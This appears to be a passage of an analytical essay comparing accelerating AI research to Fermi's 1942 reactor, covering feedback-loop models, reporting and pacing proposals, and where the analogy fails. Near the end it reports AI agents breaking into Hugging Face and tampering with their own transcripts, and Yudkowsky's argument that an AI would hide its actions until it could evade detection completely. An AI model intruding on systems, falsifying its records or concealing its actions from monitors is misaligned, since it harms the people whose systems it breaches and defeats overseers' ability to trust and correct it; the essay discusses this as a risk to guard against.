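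Suppose a laboratory's software progress is 1.25 times as fast as it would be without feedback, then 1.43, 1.67 and 2 times as fast in the next three half-years. The inverses of these speed-ups are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and at that rate they would reach zero in another two and a half years, even though the speed-ups themselves may not look alarming.

A real reading from AI research would be much less clear. Fermi's neutron source was the spontaneous fission of uranium, which continued whatever the crew did. The equivalent baseline in AI research is the progress that people and hardware would make without AI's help, and nobody can observe that directly once AI is used throughout the work. METR's estimates of the recent pace at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Even if feedback caused the whole speed-up, the inverse of that multiple could be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.34.

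The line might also never reach zero. Suppose r, the returns to research, is 0.8. As AI takes over all the research, loop strength rises towards 0.8 and stops there, so the inverse levels off at 0.2. The first four readings could be the same as in the example, and anyone who extended the line would predict a crossing that never comes. Fermi guarded against this mistake in the pile by correcting for size. A similar correction for AI would need a separate estimate of r, and current estimates fall on both sides of one.

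Ord argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Near the border between explosive and non-explosive growth, small differences matter so much that rough data may not show which side a process is on. He still treats accelerating returns as some evidence of an explosion, and would also look at how the returns are changing and how far the generation time could fall.

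### Crossing without noticing

Someone who watches only the pace of progress may not notice when the reproduction number R passes one. In Burtsev's model, the growth rate of a small extra improvement changes smoothly from negative to positive as R rises past that point. At R = 1.05, the extra improvement would take about 21 years to double, given the same research delay and speed that produced a doubling time of 5.5 years at R = 1.2.

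A pile changes slowly near its threshold too. Fermi found that with one of the control strips a centimetre from its critical position, activity took about four hours to grow by a factor of 2.7. Just below the threshold, activity also took a long time to level off, so an observer who stopped watching too early could have mistaken a subcritical pile for a supercritical one.

This is compatible with the inverse count, which measures amplification below the threshold rather than growth above it. Burtsev also recommends tracking whether each gain in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next. He thinks this change might be detectable before the most visible acceleration.

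A crossing that nobody notices is also slow, which leaves time to respond if R stays near one. But a slow start is only limited reassurance, because progress in AI research can itself raise R, by letting AI take over more of the work or by improving how well its results reach the next model. In a pile, by contrast, k stays roughly where the operator leaves the rods.

### Pacing proposals as changes to the loop

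In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, cutting hardware, money or staff slows progress without changing R. To lower R, a policy has to reduce how much AI helps research, how much of that help reaches the next system, or how much laboratories gain from one another's advances.

Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on tasks with checkable answers. Reporting wouldn't change the feedback loop itself, but it would show whether rounds were getting shorter, which, under his theorem, determines whether growth is singular. A laboratory with many overlapping loops has no single generation time, so the rules would have to specify which loops to count. GovAI would also have laboratories report figures such as the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the split of spending between people, experiments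 and AI labour. Laboratories use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders may see none of this unless reporting is compulsory.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for binding technical tests of AI models, like those the Federal Aviation Administration requires for aircraft. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed lengthening the delay by waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

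Such a wait would make a six-month round a third to a half longer. At R = 1.2, the shortest possible doubling time for an extra improvement in Burtsev's model would rise from 1.9 years to between 2.5 and 2.8 years. The same wait would make a one-month round three to four times as long. The rule would therefore slow the loop relatively little while rounds are long, and most when they become short. It would not change R, so a loop that amplifies improvements would continue to do so.

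The wait also doesn't limit how much each round adds. Waits of 60 to 90 days would still allow four to six rounds a year, and if each round doubled AI's efficiency, it would rise 16-fold to 64-fold in a year. Both Ord and GovAI list limits on how far capability can rise in a given period, which would address this more directly. Depending on how "much stronger" is defined, a laboratory could also make a long series of modest improvements without triggering the wait. If such improvements could sustain acceleration on their own, the wait would lose most of its effect, as delayed neutrons do in a prompt critical pile.

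In the 2021 exchange, Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were at first unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. A pause could create that situation if it kept AI out of research while AI's abilities kept growing. This is less of a concern with Amodei's wait than with a long ban, because the wait is short.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks for less than any of these measures. Its signatories want the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter does not call for a change of pace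 now. In reactor terms, the signatories want control rods built but leave open when to insert them. By early August, Willison (2026) had counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. How well the charge fits depends on the details of the rule. A wait that applies only to much stronger models would mainly affect the leading companies, including Anthropic, while compulsory tests and audits could favour large companies, which can more easily afford them. A rule might be worth having even if the company proposing it stood to gain. The GovAI paper, whose co-authors include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, acknowledges that a government could use badly designed powers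 to slow every company except one it favoured. It also lists delayed benefits, such as new medical treatments, as a drawback of pacing.

### Where the reactor comparison fails

Fermi's team had already tested its controls. Cadmium strips kept the pile subcritical, and magnets held two safety rods that weights would pull in automatically if the neutron count passed a set limit. Nobody has shown that any comparable measure would bring AI research below its threshold.

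The nearest thing to a trial so far came after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. This shows that a laboratory can pause after something has gone wrong, but not whether a pause would hold across the industry or whether the loop would be any weaker when training resumed.

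The instruments were also more trustworthy in 1942, because neutrons cannot deliberately evade a counter, as an AI might. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to conceal only 95 percent of what it was doing would expect to be caught, so it would wait until it could conceal everything before acting. Its operators might then see nothing wrong until it was too late. This case is hypothetical, but GovAI reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Measurements of AI research that rely on AI systems' own records would therefore need independent checks.

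Finally, Fermi's team controlled the only pile that was close to critical. Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* describes how, on 1 December 1942, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson became certain that the pile would sustain a chain reaction once they withdrew the rods. They locked the rods and left the start-up for the next day, when Fermi could be there. Nobody in Chicago knew how far Germany was from a bomb, so the team felt some pressure from a rival, but a night's delay did it almost no harm.

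An AI laboratory that waits alone may lose much more, especially when AI is improving quickly, because the same three months then leave it much further behind. Laboratories would therefore find it easiest to agree to wait before progress is fast enough to make waiting seem urgent, and each would need a way to verify that the others were waiting too.
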